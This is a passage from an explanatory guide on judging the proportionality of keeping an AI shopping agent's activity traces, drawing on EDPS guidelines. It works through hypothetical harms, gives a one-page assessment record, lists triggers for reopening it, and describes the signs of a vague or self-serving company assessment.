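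**A severe but rare harm.** Suppose the agent can also buy a farm chemical that terrorists could use in a bomb, and each year there is a 1 in 50 chance of an attack that kills 100 people. The incident table would record this as 0.02 incidents a year, although it means an expected two deaths a year. Investigators might not learn of a plot for eight months. If 3,000 users a year buy the chemical, keeping all their traces for the additional 275 days adds 825,000 user-days, about 0.15% of what the company's proposal would add. Keeping only the traces of those purchases would add even less.

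The majority in *Shvidler* said that a very important public interest may justify a less direct connection between a measure and its aim. That helps here, because nobody can prove in advance that a trace would stop an attack, but it doesn't justify keeping everyone's traces just in case. If the seller already has to check and store the buyer's name, the trace may add so little that 90 days is enough for these purchases too. The EDPS (2019) likewise judges a new law's benefit by what it adds to existing laws.

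**A government that controls the courts.** According to the same guidelines, EU judges have held that a law compromises the essence of a right if people have no legal remedy, and have said that a lack of independent review could too. The assessment would therefore end before any weighing. The company could delete each trace when the task finished and give the user a signed purchase record to store on their own phone. The signature would prove to a shop or ombudsman that the record was genuine. Police could still seize phones, but only one at a time. Someone who lost their phone might lose their refund, and engineers would have little to study.

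Except where the government controls the courts, the verdict on traces changes because the balance of gain and harm does. The identifier and the keys still fail for individual users, mainly because a less intrusive option works almost as well, whether a person is buying shampoo or seeing a cardiologist.

### A one-page record

The EDPS (2020) condensed its method into eight steps, beginning with a factual description of the measure and the rights it limits. An assessor can adapt these steps for each proposal. Here is the record for the traces.

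| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Traces of a shopping and appointments agent with 2 million users |
| Who answers to whom | The company, to an ombudsman for refunds and a consumer regulator for faults; users who commit fraud, to a court |
| Possible consequences | A refund, an order to fix or suspend the agent, or a prosecution |
| Permitted recipients | The user; the ombudsman, by order number; engineers, without names; police, for one account with a judge's approval |
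| Prohibited uses | Advertising, recommendations, insurance and staff appraisal |
| Strongest objection | A trace can show where someone in hiding now lives |
| Response to it | Remove delivery addresses once the order arrives, unless there is a dispute |
| Rejected alternatives | 30 days for everything (28 fewer incidents); 365 days (550 million more user-days for 12 incidents) |
| Verdict | Accept with limits |
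| Deletion | Browsing and reasoning by day 30; requests by day 90; purchase records by day 365; held records 30 days after the dispute ends |
| Remaining harm | About 12 users a year may get no explanation; a breach could expose 90 days of everyone's requests |
| Weakest evidence | Reporting times, which come from the company and cover one year |
| Responsibility and review | A named assessor, and a review within 12 months |

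A company will want to leave the entry on remaining harm blank more than any other. The entry should state who bears the harm so that those people can object.

The deletion periods are maximums. When a draft EU law set a five-year limit on keeping personal data, the EDPS worried that people would treat five years as the normal period. It suggested the wording "no longer than necessary" and in any event no longer than five years.

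### When to reopen it

A review date isn't enough, because the facts can change the week after approval. Any of these events should reopen the record:

- Reports after 90 days exceed 24 a year, twice the expected number.
- The agent takes on a new kind of task, or the average user delegates twice as much to it.
- The company adds a recipient or a purpose, or another firm buys it.
- A court order or new law overrides the deletion dates.
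- Someone steals or misuses the records.
- A less intrusive tool becomes available.
- The number of incidents falls sharply.

People tend to forget the last of these. If better software cut the incidents from 400 to 100, going from 30 days to 90 would reach only seven more incidents instead of 28, and each would take about 17 million user-days. The case for 90 days would then be weak. The EDPS guidelines advise lawmakers to monitor a threat so that they can lift a measure when the threat declines, and to have independent oversight so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent. The ombudsman and users' groups should therefore be able to reopen the record without the company's permission.

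### Signs of a bad assessment

Suppose the company had submitted this instead: "We retain activity data for as long as required to promote trust and safety, and may share relevant information with partners." An assessor should send it back, even though it sounds responsible. "Trust and safety" doesn't identify a forum or a question. "As long as required" doesn't set a deletion date, and the EDPS considers such wording too vague for legislation. "Relevant information" could include anything, and "partners" could include an insurer.

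A longer document can hide the same faults. If it includes no rejected alternative, the company probably chose the tool first and wrote the reasons afterwards. The company may also count what existing records already achieve as a benefit of the tool, for example by crediting the 365-day proposal with solving all 400 incidents instead of the 12 it adds over the 90-day one. The assessor should also check whom the company consulted. If it heard from thousands of satisfied customers but no refuge, union or consumer group, it hasn't yet asked the people most likely to be harmed.
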